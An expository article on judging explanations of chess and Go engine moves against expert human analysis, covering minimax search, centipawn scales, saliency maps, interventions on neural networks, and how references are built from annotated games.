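# Evaluating explanations of chess and Go engines against expert human analysis

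## What engines report and what an explanation adds

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion at chess in 1997, and chess programs moved steadily further beyond human level over the next two decades (Silver, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. These programs output moves and numbers, but not reasons. According to Hebbar, Sheng, Oh and colleagues (2026) in *Hallucinations on the Board*, engines have largely solved the problem of finding strong moves, but explaining those moves remains an open problem.

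Researchers now extract reasons for moves from engines or have language models write them. A strong move can have several true reasons, so there is no answer key for judging these explanations. Researchers instead compare them with expert human analysis, meaning what strong players have said or written about the same positions.

### One position, two pawn moves

In a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, who have both been world champion, Anand played Black and pushed a pawn to d4. The engine Stockfish pushes a pawn to c4 instead. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) opens with this position.

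Stockfish reports a best move, a score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and a principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides that follows. Here the best move is c4. Suppose, using invented numbers, that c4 scores +90 for Black and Anand's move, d4, scores +10. Anand then learns that d4 lost most of a pawn's worth of advantage, and he gets a line of play to study.

He would probably also want to know whether c4 is good because of what it does to White's pieces or d4 is bad because of something it gives away. He might ask what Black should aim for if White leaves the principal variation on the next move, and whether the same push would be right in a similar position. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes an interview in which Anand, speaking of chess engines in general, said that players can still disagree with an engine, but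 "we have lost the ability to explain why".

In the program's FAQ, Stockfish's developers do not claim that it explains its moves. Stockfish provides evaluations and a best move, and even labels like "blunder" come from the websites and interfaces that build on its output.

### How an engine reaches a move

An engine tries each available move, then each reply, and scores the positions that result. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that hurts most, and it picks the move that holds up best under that assumption. The procedure has the name minimax. With two replies for White after each of Black's moves, and more invented scores from Black's side, it looks like this:

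| Black's move | White's reply A | White's reply B | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| c4 | +90 | +140 | +90 |
| d4 | +10 | +200 | +10 |

The engine plays c4, although d4 has the largest number in the table, because White would never allow the +200. The principal variation starts with c4 and reply A, so it doesn't show what is wrong with d4. That is in another branch of the search, and to see it a player has to run the engine on d4 separately or request several lines at once. Stockfish's developers advise against requesting several lines when the aim is to find the strongest move, because the extra lines take computing effort away from the best one.

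A real engine repeats the procedure one ply (a single move by one player) deeper at a time. White has 20 legal moves in the starting position, and a player usually has many more in the middle of a game, so even at millions of positions per second an exhaustive search reaches only perhaps 8 or 10 plies. Stockfish goes much deeper by discarding most branches early (pruning) and searching other unpromising ones only to a shallow depth (reductions). It searches some important moves, such as checks, further than the rest (extensions).

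The developers estimate that Stockfish 15.1, at a depth of 50 plies, considers about 1.5 moves per ply. This figure is the number of positions searched, raised to the power of one over the depth, so Stockfish searches roughly 640 million positions (1.5 to the power of 50) to choose one move. Because it prunes the other moves, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a search without pruning would have found.

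An evaluation function produces the scores at the ends of the branches. In older engines, as Silver and colleagues describe them, grandmasters chose the features by hand and programmers tuned the weights, so anyone who read the code could look up what the program counted. Stockfish now uses a neural network. Training sets its weights, which have no labels to show what they measure. The network is small enough to run in under a microsecond, which is necessary because the search uses it millions of times a second.

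Leela Chess Zero, another leading chess engine, relies much more on its neural network than Stockfish does. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) uses a Leela network with 240 million parameters. The network takes in the board square by square and outputs a weighting over the legal moves and the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. It plays at close to superhuman strength without search. In Stockfish, much of the reason for a move lies in the branches searched, while in a Leela network that plays without search, the reason can only lie inside the network.

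Go engines such as KataGo also combine a neural network with search, but they report the score as an expected lead in points, the unit that decides a game of Go.

### Reading a centipawn score

A score of +1.00, or 100 centipawns, used to mean an advantage worth about one pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results. On the new scale +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. Cui and colleagues and Press and Golubev both convert centipawns into a chance of winning with a different formula, from the chess website Lichess:

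win chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

The Lichess figure is 50% at a score of zero and 59% at +100. It can hardly be a chance of winning in the same sense, because Stockfish playing itself nearly always draws from a score of zero. It behaves more like an expected result, with a draw counted as half a point.

The displayed number can also change between versions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) lists a Stockfish update that changed the displayed centipawns and win probabilities without changing how the engine plays. A study that counts a move as a mistake when it loses, say, 75 centipawns should therefore report its engine version.

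With those cautions, researchers treat deep engine analysis as ground truth about moves, but there is no comparable authority on the reasons behind them. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that engines are not formally optimal but still use their moves and scores as ground truth. Bhaskar and colleagues do the same when the engine has searched for long enough.

### The forms an explanation takes

In another Carlsen–Anand game from 2019, a rapid game in Kolkata, White's queen gave check on g5, and Anand, again with Black, had to decide where to put his king. McGourty (2019), in *Tata Steel India Day 3*, calls the king move to f8 essential. Anand went to h7 and lost. Carlsen said publicly afterwards that Black had needed to go to f8 to protect f7, where Black had a pawn.

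A saliency map of the move to f8 would give every piece or square a number for how much it mattered. If the method works, the pawn on f7 and the white queen should get high numbers. One common way to compute such a map is to remove a piece, rerun the engine and measure how much its assessment of the move changes. The resulting picture highlights some pieces on the board, but the viewer has to work out how those pieces are related.

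A concept is a named idea that players use, in this case king safety. For a long time, people identified concepts by studying engine games by hand. Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, mention that chess writers noticed how AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught engine, often played on the edges of the board with moves such as a4 and h4. Researchers can also look for concepts inside the network. They train a simple linear model on the numbers that a layer produces for many positions, to detect whether, for instance, one side has an extra pawn or both its bishops. They can also write a concept as a short program that returns yes or no for any position, which makes it a motif. Concepts are appealing because they carry over from one position to another, but Cui and colleagues object that they are often too abstract to play from. "King safety"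 would not have told Anand which square to choose.

A contrastive explanation compares a move with a named alternative, for example by noting that the king protects f7 from f8 but not from h7. Press and Golubev base their whole method on this form, asking what becomes true after one move but not after the other. They compare positions several moves into the continuations from each move, because the point of a good move often isn't visible on the board immediately. If the moves are c4 and d4, the difference might be a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) or a restricted enemy piece that appears only in the c4 continuations.

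Written commentary is the loosest form and can include all of the above. On the king move to f8, McGourty gives the moves that would have followed and judges that Black has stabilised for the moment and can look for counterplay with his e-pawn and his more active pieces. Bhaskar and colleagues have trained a language model, QUEEN, to produce such prose together with a move, a principal variation and a score. In one example, Black promotes a pawn to a queen with check, White's king captures the new queen, and Black's king then takes a rook. The prose describes those captures, and the score puts Black about five pawns ahead. Cui and colleagues want commentary to cover more than one line, and their descriptions are plans for answering several different replies.

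### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the engine computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a knowledgeable human. An explanation can have one without the other, as the choice between c4 and d4 can illustrate.

Suppose that Stockfish chose c4 over d4 only because its search found that d4 allows a capture eight plies later that loses Black a pawn. A commentator who has not seen that branch writes that c4 gains space and cramps White's bishop. A master finds this plausible because pawn moves often gain space, but the comment is unfaithful because space did not affect the result of the search.

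Suppose somebody makes a saliency map for c4 by removing pieces, and removing a black pawn on h7, at the far edge of the board, causes the largest change. In one long branch, that pawn guards a square that White's knight needs. The map accurately reflects the computation, but most masters would take the result for a bug. In a more extreme case, a printout of all 640 million positions would be about as faithful as an explanation can get and of no use to anyone. Cui and colleagues make a milder form of this complaint when they call engine output accurate but cumbersome to interpret.

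Carlsen's remark about f7 fits neither of these cases, because he was giving a player's reason for a move, not one extracted from an engine. His reason is convincing and true of the position, since a king on f8 does protect f7. Only experiments on Stockfish could show whether its preference for f8 depended on that pawn. Agreement with Carlsen therefore shows that an explanation is good chess, but not that it is faithful to the engine.

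Cui and colleagues call a description "faithful" if it preserves the engine's strategy, so that a player who reads it can find the intended moves. A description could meet this definition while giving reasons that had no part in the engine's computation. Press and Golubev avoid the word and state that their score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

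### Who counts as an expert

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points in a match between them. At the Wijk aan Zee tournament in January 2019, Carlsen was rated 2835 and Anand 2773, according to the game record on Lichess, so Carlsen could expect about 59% of the points against Anand.

A rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings in the same pool of players. Bhaskar and colleagues give 2730 as the median grandmaster's rating for blitz (very fast) games on Lichess. That is close to the 2773 of Anand, a five-time world champion, but the two ratings come from different pools and don't show that the typical grandmaster is nearly his equal. For the same reason, a "2000-rated player" in one study may be much weaker or stronger than in another. Engines are not on the human scale at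 all. Stockfish's developers point out that a proper comparison would need a human who could draw and win at least a few games against the program.

Titles are a less precise guide but can be used in more settings. The international chess federation, FIDE, awards the titles of candidate master, FIDE master, international master and grandmaster, in rising order, and some national federations award their own national master title. Bhaskar and colleagues count 1,899 grandmasters as of 2 October 2026, fewer than one in ten thousand active online players.

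Few studies recruit many grandmasters. Schut and colleagues worked with four. None of the fifteen "chess masters" who judged explanations for Press and Golubev was a grandmaster; nine were FIDE masters, three were international masters, two were national masters and one was a candidate master. Cui and colleagues recruited 30 university students to play from written descriptions. The 25 who reported a Chess.com rating ranged from below 800, beginner level, to at most 2000, the level of a strong club player. The students' role was to use the descriptions, not to provide expert judgment, and what helps them may not help masters. In Go, where strong players hold dan grades, Press and Golubev took their positions from games in which both players were at least 7 dan.

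## Why a strong move has no single correct explanation

Someone who asks why a move was played may want to know what computation produced it, what facts of the position make it good, or what would help a player find it. These answers can differ even when the move is checkmate.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and a knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from capturing it.

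The Leela network in their study, playing without search, gave the mate a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture, fxg7+, and 26.1% to a different queen capture, Qxd7. When the researchers removed White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate, the mate's probability rose to 91.7%. Any explanation of what this network computed therefore has to mention the g2 pawn, which a chess teacher would ignore. A player who overlooked the mate might get more from the advice to look at every check first than from either of these explanations.

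### The computation

In principle, a complete account of the computation would be Stockfish's whole search, or every number a Leela network calculates to choose its move. One Leela network has 109 million parameters, and its calculation for a single move includes about 1.5 million attention entries, which are numbers that set how much one square draws on information from another.

Somebody has to shorten such a record before it is useful, and nothing in the record determines what to keep. A principal variation keeps one line. Press and Golubev sample several lines after each move, and Cui and colleagues keep the opponent's three best replies at each turn, as ranked by the engine. In a five-ply puzzle, the opponent moves twice. With about 35 legal moves each time, the solver may face 35 × 35 = 1,225 different lines. Keeping three replies per turn reduces these to nine. A coach might instead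 keep the replies that human opponents play most often. Both selections would be accurate excerpts of the same strategy, but they could lead to quite different explanations.

Turning the excerpt into prose loses more information. Cui and colleagues found that language models typically played worse from written descriptions than from the shortened tree of moves itself.

Sometimes the full record contains no single deciding reason. Suppose two replies to d4 each bring Black's score down to +10. If we delete one of them from the search, minimax still scores d4 at +10 because of the other. An explanation that names either reply is true, but the choice between them is arbitrary.

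### What the rules prove

Under the rules of chess, every position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. The result is known for certain in forced mates, where a program can check every defence, and in endgames with few pieces. For these endgames, programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate and stored the results in tablebases, which are complete for positions with up to seven pieces, kings included. Forced mates and tablebases provide ground truth about which moves win, but an engine's score for any other position is an estimate.

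Even when a move's value is certain, there can be many proofs of it. To prove a mate in two, White needs a first move and a mating move against every legal reply. If Black has three replies and White has two mating moves after each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 proofs that the same first move wins.

Press and Golubev left forced mates out of their test positions because they regard the mating line as the explanation. That is reasonable when the defender has only one legal reply. In a puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), White moves a knight to g6, Black's only legal reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. When the defender has several legal replies, one line is only part of the proof, because the proof must cover every reply.

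A proof is also not yet a reason that a person could remember. Put White's king on d4 and a white pawn on e4, with Black's king alone on e7 and White to move. White has eight legal moves. The king move to e5 wins, and the other seven draw. A tablebase gives these results and nothing further, while players have at least two standard explanations:

- After Ke5 the kings face each other with one square between them, and Black has to move and give way. Players call this the opposition.
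- White's king wants to reach d6, e6 or f6, because from any of these key squares it can escort the pawn to promotion. After Ke5 Black cannot keep it out of all three.

Both explanations are correct and short. An answer key that contained only the opposition would mark the key squares wrong.

### The player and the alternative

The explanation that helps a player find Ke5 depends on what the player already knows. A club player can find the move from "take the opposition", but a beginner won't know what that means. Cui and colleagues saw a similar effect in their language models. The weaker of two models often gained more from a description because the stronger one already found many of the moves unaided.

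It also depends on which move the player would have made instead. In the same ending, the reason for Ke5 changes with the alternative:

| Alternative to Ke5 | What Black does | Why Ke5 is better |
|---|---|---|
| Kd5 | Plays Kd7 and takes the opposition | It takes the opposition first |
| e5 (pawn move) | Plays Ke6 and blocks the pawn | It gets the king ahead of the pawn |
| Kc5 | Plays Ke6, so that White's king must turn back to save the pawn | It keeps the pawn guarded |

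The reasons are not interchangeable. The last two would not help a player choose between Ke5 and Kd5, because a king on d5 is also ahead of the pawn and guards it.

Press and Golubev give an example from a full middlegame position in which the best move is the pawn capture cxd4 and the second-best is the queen capture Qxb5. The statement "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of positions that follow cxd4 and false of positions that follow Qxb5, so it separates the two moves. They then compared two continuations after cxd4, in one of which the stronger side later made a weaker move and lost its advantage. The pawn was on d6 in both, so the statement no longer explained the difference.

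Comparing a move with a different alternative would also bring largely different parts of a network into the explanation. Lin and colleagues broke their network's computation down into features, each of which responds to some pattern on the board. For the network's top two moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each move. On average, only 7% of all the features on either list appeared on both. When both moves started from the same square, the figure was 14%.

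Researchers can decide in advance who an explanation is for and which alternative move it compares against, and a study that does so should report both choices. Even then, a move can have more than one good explanation. In a king and pawn endgame that is certainly won, for example, a player can explain the winning move by the opposition or by the key squares.

### An answer key for check and checkmate

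The best attempt at an answer key for chess explanations is *Check Mate* (Mücke and Pfahler, 2022), which covers only whether a position is no check, check or checkmate, not which moves are good. Mücke and Pfahler took Lichess games from May 2021 that ended in checkmate, skipped the first ten moves of each, and extracted 30 million positions, about ten million with each label.

For every position, a program computes masks, or sets of highlighted squares. The "no check" mask contains all squares that the opponent controls, and the king is safe because it stands on none of them. The "check" mask contains the start and end squares of all legal moves, since a player with a legal move isn't checkmated. The "checkmate" mask contains the square of each piece whose removal would undo the mate. Mücke and Pfahler call the masks "near ground-truth" explanations.

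They then trained a neural network to assign the three labels, which it did correctly for 99% of 10,000 new positions. They ran several attribution methods on it (procedures that compute a saliency map from a network) and measured how far each map was from the mask. Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over the 64 squares and takes the root, so it depends on how large a method's numbers are. Correlation distance compares only the pattern: 0 means the same pattern as the mask and 1 means no relation to it. These are the averages for four of the methods:

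| Method | No check, correlation distance | Check, correlation distance | Checkmate, correlation distance | Checkmate, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 10.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 29.3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | not reported | not reported | 0.41 | 3.0 |

Mücke and Pfahler conclude that Guided Grad-CAM came closest to the masks. That holds for Euclidean distance on "no check" and "check", but integrated gradients did slightly better on checkmate. By correlation distance, occlusion reproduced the checkmate masks almost perfectly, although its Euclidean distance was more than three times that of Guided Grad-CAM. Occlusion probably succeeded because it blanks out parts of the input, much like the removal test that defines the mask. A different, equally valid mask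 could have favoured a different method.

The paper acknowledges that other masks would be valid and that "none of these explanations is the perfect explanation". The mask for "no check" would also work for "check", and vice versa. The paper therefore provides all three masks for every position and lets users choose.

The removal test can also fail when two pieces guard the same escape square. Removing either one leaves the mate intact, so the mask can omit both, even though the mate needs at least one of them.

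A large distance between a map and its mask is also hard to interpret. In one checkmate, a black queen on h5 attacks White's king on h3. The mask includes a black pawn on f4, which guards an escape square, and White's own pawn on g2, which blocks another. Four attribution methods gave both pawns low values. The methods may have missed something the network used. Or the network may recognise many mates from a queen near a king and hardly use the pawns, in which case the maps were faithful. The distance is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true. On "no check", where the maps had almost no relation to the masks, Mücke and Pfahler infer that the network relied on other criteria.

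The approach can extend to any label that a program can decide from the rules. Mücke and Pfahler suggest labels for which player has more material or controls more squares, and they mention Go as another source of data. Whether c4 is better than d4 is not such a label, because a program would need an engine's estimate and a threshold to decide it. Removing a piece would also change both the material balance and whatever the piece was doing. Forced mates and tablebase endings don't require an estimate, but removing a piece still causes the same problem. In the ending with Ke5, the removal test would highlight only the pawn, because the kings can't be removed. White cannot win without the pawn, but this doesn't help choose between Ke5 and Kd5. Even for puzzles with a single solution, researchers have had to ask experts which pieces matter.

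### Interventions on a network

A serious objection to all this is that the computation is a physical process that researchers can experiment on. If they change one part of a network and its move changes, that part was a cause of the move, whatever a grandmaster thinks. Such experiments might supply ground truth for faithfulness without any experts.

Jenner and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on the 109-million-parameter Leela network to test whether it works out future moves internally or relies on surface patterns of the current board. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's.

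Their main test is activation patching. The researchers run the network on the original position, but at one layer they replace the numbers stored for one square with those from the corrupted copy. They then measure how far the probability of the correct move falls. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, they would replace the numbers for h4, where White's rook will land two plies after the knight move. Across the puzzles, patching this future square in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Measured in log odds, the most influential of the remaining squares had less than a third of this effect.

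They also found one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carries information from the future square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting just one of its entries to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting a 50% probability to 18%. A small model trained to read the third move (White's second) from the network's internal numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

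These results refute the claim that the network solves such puzzles from surface patterns alone, which a panel of experts could not have done. But Jenner and colleagues say that they don't have a precise description of how the look-ahead works, and that they studied only one line of play per puzzle.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later sorted the puzzles by the squares on which the moves land. The attention head mattered most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The first two moves share a square in 83% of the puzzles selected for the original study, compared with 47% before selection, so the first account mainly described puzzles of that type. Cruz also found effects of moves up to the seventh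 and evidence that the network considers more than one line.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the same network on puzzles that it gets wrong. In 8,648 of them, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not at the output. Repeating the look-ahead tests on these puzzles gave similar but somewhat smaller effects. The evidence for look-ahead is thus much the same whether or not the network plays the winning move, so look-ahead cannot be the whole reason for its choice.

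Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they altered the network's internal numbers to give the opponent's threats less weight, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. This is good evidence that something related to safety contributes to the failures, but they acknowledge that they have no precise account of the mechanism.

The size of an effect also depends on the intervention. In the position with the mate on h7, Lin and colleagues found three features that carry the bishop's control of h7 from d3. Cutting the connection from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of the mate only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. The bishop can therefore appear either barely relevant to the network or decisive, depending on the intervention. Lin and colleagues say that removing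 any single feature has a weak effect because features at other layers play a similar role, much as a second guard can hide the importance of the first in a checkmate mask. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), on latent reasoning in chess, uses six types of intervention because earlier work showed that the choice of corruption and replacement value can change the conclusion.

The location of a computation can also change. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the computation behind knight forks in one unchanged network moves to deeper layers as the skill setting rises.

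More and better tests may not narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which has four possible inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input values is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that perfectly reproduced its behaviour when run alone. Each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

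They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and testing whether interventions on the network had the same effects as interventions on each algorithm. The effects matched perfectly for both. Larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say the problem could be milder in large ones, though they think this would need to be demonstrated. The evidence from larger networks isn't encouraging. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study, and that redundant pathways make its role hard to prove strictly.

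Méloux and colleagues also describe a more relaxed position, under which several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. This seems the sensible standard for evaluating chess explanations. An intervention can show that an explanation is unfaithful, and an explanation that survives many different interventions deserves more trust than an untested one. But passing such tests does not make it the only correct explanation or the standard for marking all others.

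### What is left for experts to judge

Suppose a master writes the reference explanation for the mate on h7. It would probably list the bishop's protection of h7 and the knight that blocks Black's rook, and an explanation that mentions both would get full marks. In this case the explanation would also describe something the network uses, although the master's list could not have established that. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers as if the rook defended h7, and the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

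An explanation of the network's uncertainty that cited the pawn on g2 would score zero and would look like a mistake to the master. Yet experiments support that explanation more strongly than anything else known about this decision.

Comparing an explanation with expert analysis therefore measures its plausibility. If the reference lists several ideas, the comparison also measures coverage, the share of the ideas known to experts that the explanation contains. As with Carlsen's remark about f7, it does not measure faithfulness. An idea missing from the reference may still be true, since the expert may have had a different alternative in mind or chosen one of several good reasons.

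## Turning expert analysis into a reference

Engine explanations have no answer key, so researchers use expert analysis as a reference instead. Few projects can pay strong players to write one from scratch, so most collect existing comments. The researchers then have to decide which statements to keep and whether anything important is missing.

### Players' comments on their own games

The chess site GameKnot lets players annotate their own games move by move. *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2018) collected 298,008 moves with comments from 11,578 of these games. The comments average about 21 words. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took one of its six chess tasks from this collection.

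Jhamtani and colleagues sorted the comments into six categories:

| Category | Example | Share of sentences | Accuracy of the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the move | "An attack on the queen" | 31.4% | 71% |
| Quality of the move | "A rook blunder" | 8.0% | 90% |
| Comparison of moves | "At this stage I figured I better move my knight" | 3.7% | 77.7% |
| Plan or rationale | "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5 and prevent Bb5" | 31.2% | 65% |
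| State of the game | "the game I should have lost turned around" | 12.6% | 87% |
| General remarks | "Protect Calvin, Hobbs" | 29.9% | 78% |

The shares add up to 117% because a comment can belong to several categories. They are also rough estimates. Two people labelled about 1,000 comments by hand, and a program learned from these which words go with each category. For comparisons, searching for words such as "better" worked better than the program. The paper counts 793 comments on quality and 5,397 comparisons in its experiments, but the table shows more comments on quality than comparisons.

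Still, it seems that only about a third of the sentences give a plan or a reason, and the program was least accurate on these. Many of the others would be useless in a reference. Crowd workers also judged that about 30% of the move descriptions in a sample were not valid for the move.

Some of the noise comes from the processing. Jhamtani and colleagues kept only comments on single moves and cut longer comments into separate sentences. The appendix to *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* includes a sentence that breaks off after the player says he rejected "11.", probably because the program treated the full stop after the move number as the end of the sentence. Another sentence says that the opponent tries his trick, without the context that would explain it.

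Players who annotate their own games know what they intended, which an outside commentator can only guess. Their comments are therefore good evidence of why they played a move, but weaker evidence of why the move is good, especially since Jhamtani and colleagues don't report how strong the players were.

### Books, tournament games and marks made to order

For *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar and colleagues accepted far fewer positions, 125 in all, to get better sources. Seventy-five come from six games in Irving Chernev's *Logical Chess: Move by Move*, a teaching book with a comment on every move. The other 50 come from a Lichess study (a shareable set of annotated games) on the 2026 Candidates Tournament. The paper calls the annotations grandmaster-level but doesn't name the study's annotator.

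Chernev wrote a teaching book, so he has to explain even routine moves, and his comments can give reasons that a stronger commentator would consider too obvious to write down. A master would want to know why a natural alternative fails, perhaps six moves later, and an explanation that covered only this could include none of the points in the book's comment. The book is a reasonable reference here because Hebbar and colleagues asked language models to write for an intermediate player, but it would be a poor test of explanations for grandmasters.

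One author also supplies 60% of the positions. If an author habitually explains moves by king safety, even sound explanations based on pawn structure will score badly on all of that author's positions. Adding more positions from the same book wouldn't help. The dataset from Harini and colleagues has this problem on a larger scale, because all 1,900 of its narrated games, with transcripts matched to the moves, come from a single YouTube channel, Agadmator's.

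A language model may also have seen Chernev's book in training, and could then repeat his reasons without working them out. This is less likely with the Candidates games because they are so recent.

Researchers can instead commission experts to produce the reference. For a test of saliency maps, three experts marked the pieces that mattered in a set of chess puzzles. Commissioned experts all answer the same question about the same positions, so researchers can compare their answers directly. But a mark on a pawn doesn't show whether the pawn matters because it guards a square or because it blocks a file, and somebody has to find and brief the experts for every new set of positions.

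### Comments on Go games

Go players have more than 600 terms for patterns on the board. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used this vocabulary to build a reference from 10,000 annotated games without judging whether any comment was right. For each position, they recorded whether the comment mentioned a term such as atari (the opponent can capture a group of stones on the next move) or ko (a shape in which the players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it). They then trained simple linear models to predict these mentions from the internal numbers of two Go networks. The predictions worked for both networks, and worked best in the later layers.

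This gives a large reference with little effort, but it records only what commentators mentioned, and they don't write "atari" every time a group is in atari. If a network detects an atari that the commentator thought too obvious to mention, the correct detection counts as a mistake.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) uses a controlled set of test cases for Go terms instead. This is easier for some terms than others. Anyone can check an atari by counting the empty points next to a group. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it, which depends on how much the opponent would lose by playing elsewhere, and strong players can disagree about that.

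Written Go commentary is also available in bulk. For *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 comments by professionals and top amateurs, each paired with a position. They used this commentary to train LoGos, a language model that chooses Go moves and explains them. They used simple rules to remove irrelevant comments, such as greetings and announcements of the winner.

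Such rules can remove a greeting but not an on-topic comment that says little. In the paper's sample from the data, a commentator suggests a move for Black at the bottom of the board and adds that Black is behind and needs extraordinary measures. If the second remark became part of a reference, an explanation could earn credit for saying that Black is losing, even if it gave no reason for a move.

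Ma and colleagues found the same problem in LoGos's own explanations when they asked human players to rate them. Of 226 answers, 218 had a correct move, but the raters judged only 125 of the explanations correct, with 40 incorrect and 61 ambiguous. An incorrect explanation might misuse a term, for example by calling D17 a star point when the star point is D16. One ambiguous explanation said that a move neutralised Black's offensive and built a solid base. That isn't wrong, but according to Ma and colleagues, a player would normally say that the move cuts Black's stones apart and punishes an overplay.

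A reference, like a rating form, needs a category for statements that are neither wrong nor informative. But the raters were told to choose "ambiguous" whenever they found it difficult to tell whether an explanation was accurate, so the 61 cases may include precise claims that a rater wasn't strong enough to check. Separate labels for "too vague" and "I can't tell" would have avoided this confusion. The paper also describes the raters inconsistently, as several top amateurs in the main text and as more than twenty amateur enthusiasts in the appendix.

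### From a paragraph to gold atoms

Hebbar and colleagues try to keep vague statements out of the reference from the start. They break each comment into atomic claims, which can be checked separately. The claims that remain after cleaning and review are the gold atoms.

A game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6. White's bishop on c4 now attacks the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. White moves the knight to g5, and an annotator writes:

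> Good! Ng5 attacks the pawn on f7 a second time, which Black must have been dreading. Black can answer with d5, blocking the bishop's line to the pawn, and after exd5 Na5 the knight attacks the bishop. White is already winning. As my first teacher used to say, attack before your opponent castles.

**Filtering.** A program searches for fixed text patterns and deletes bare move notation, one-word verdicts and stock phrases. Here it deletes "Good!".

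**Splitting.** A language model, GPT-5.4, splits the rest into single facts. The paper prints detailed instructions for splitting commentary, which tell the model to leave out history and quotations, what a player feared or intended, general advice, and loose judgements such as "creates pressure". The model therefore drops Black's dread and the teacher's saying.

**Keeping the move sequence.** Each atom repeats the moves that lead to it. This produces five atoms:

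- After Ng5, White's knight and bishop both attack the pawn on f7.
- After Ng5, Black can play d5.
- After Ng5 d5, Black's pawn blocks the bishop's line to f7.
- After Ng5 d5 exd5 Na5, Black's knight attacks the bishop on c4.
- After Ng5, White is winning.

If the fourth atom left out its moves, it would read "the knight attacks the bishop". A checker looking at the board right after Ng5 would mark this false, because no knight attacks a bishop in that position.

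**Comparing with the engine.** Hebbar and colleagues reject annotations that contradict the engine's evaluation. An engine scores this position as close to level, so they would reject the claim that White is winning. The paper doesn't specify whether to discard only that claim, which would leave four atoms, or the whole comment, which would leave the position without a reference. The procedure also drops positions whose comments contain no concrete analysis.

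Experts then review the atoms. A reviewer might delete "Black can play d5" because it only states that a move is legal, leaving three atoms.

These small decisions affect the scores, because Hebbar and colleagues grade an explanation by the share of gold atoms it covers. Suppose an explanation says only that Ng5 attacks f7 with a second piece, which is the point of the move. It covers one atom in four, or one in three if the reviewer deletes the legal move, or one in two if the reviewer instead merges everything about Black's defence into a single atom. Three of the four original atoms concern Black's reply just because the annotator wrote more about it.

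The instructions would exclude much of the vague language that the LoGos raters called ambiguous. They also exclude some of what makes a teaching comment useful, such as the advice to "attack before your opponent castles", which a learner can apply in the next game. The four atoms that remain are true only of this opening. An explanation scored against a reference made this way gets more credit for concrete facts about the position than for principles, even when the source is a book for learners.

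### Comments that contradict the engine

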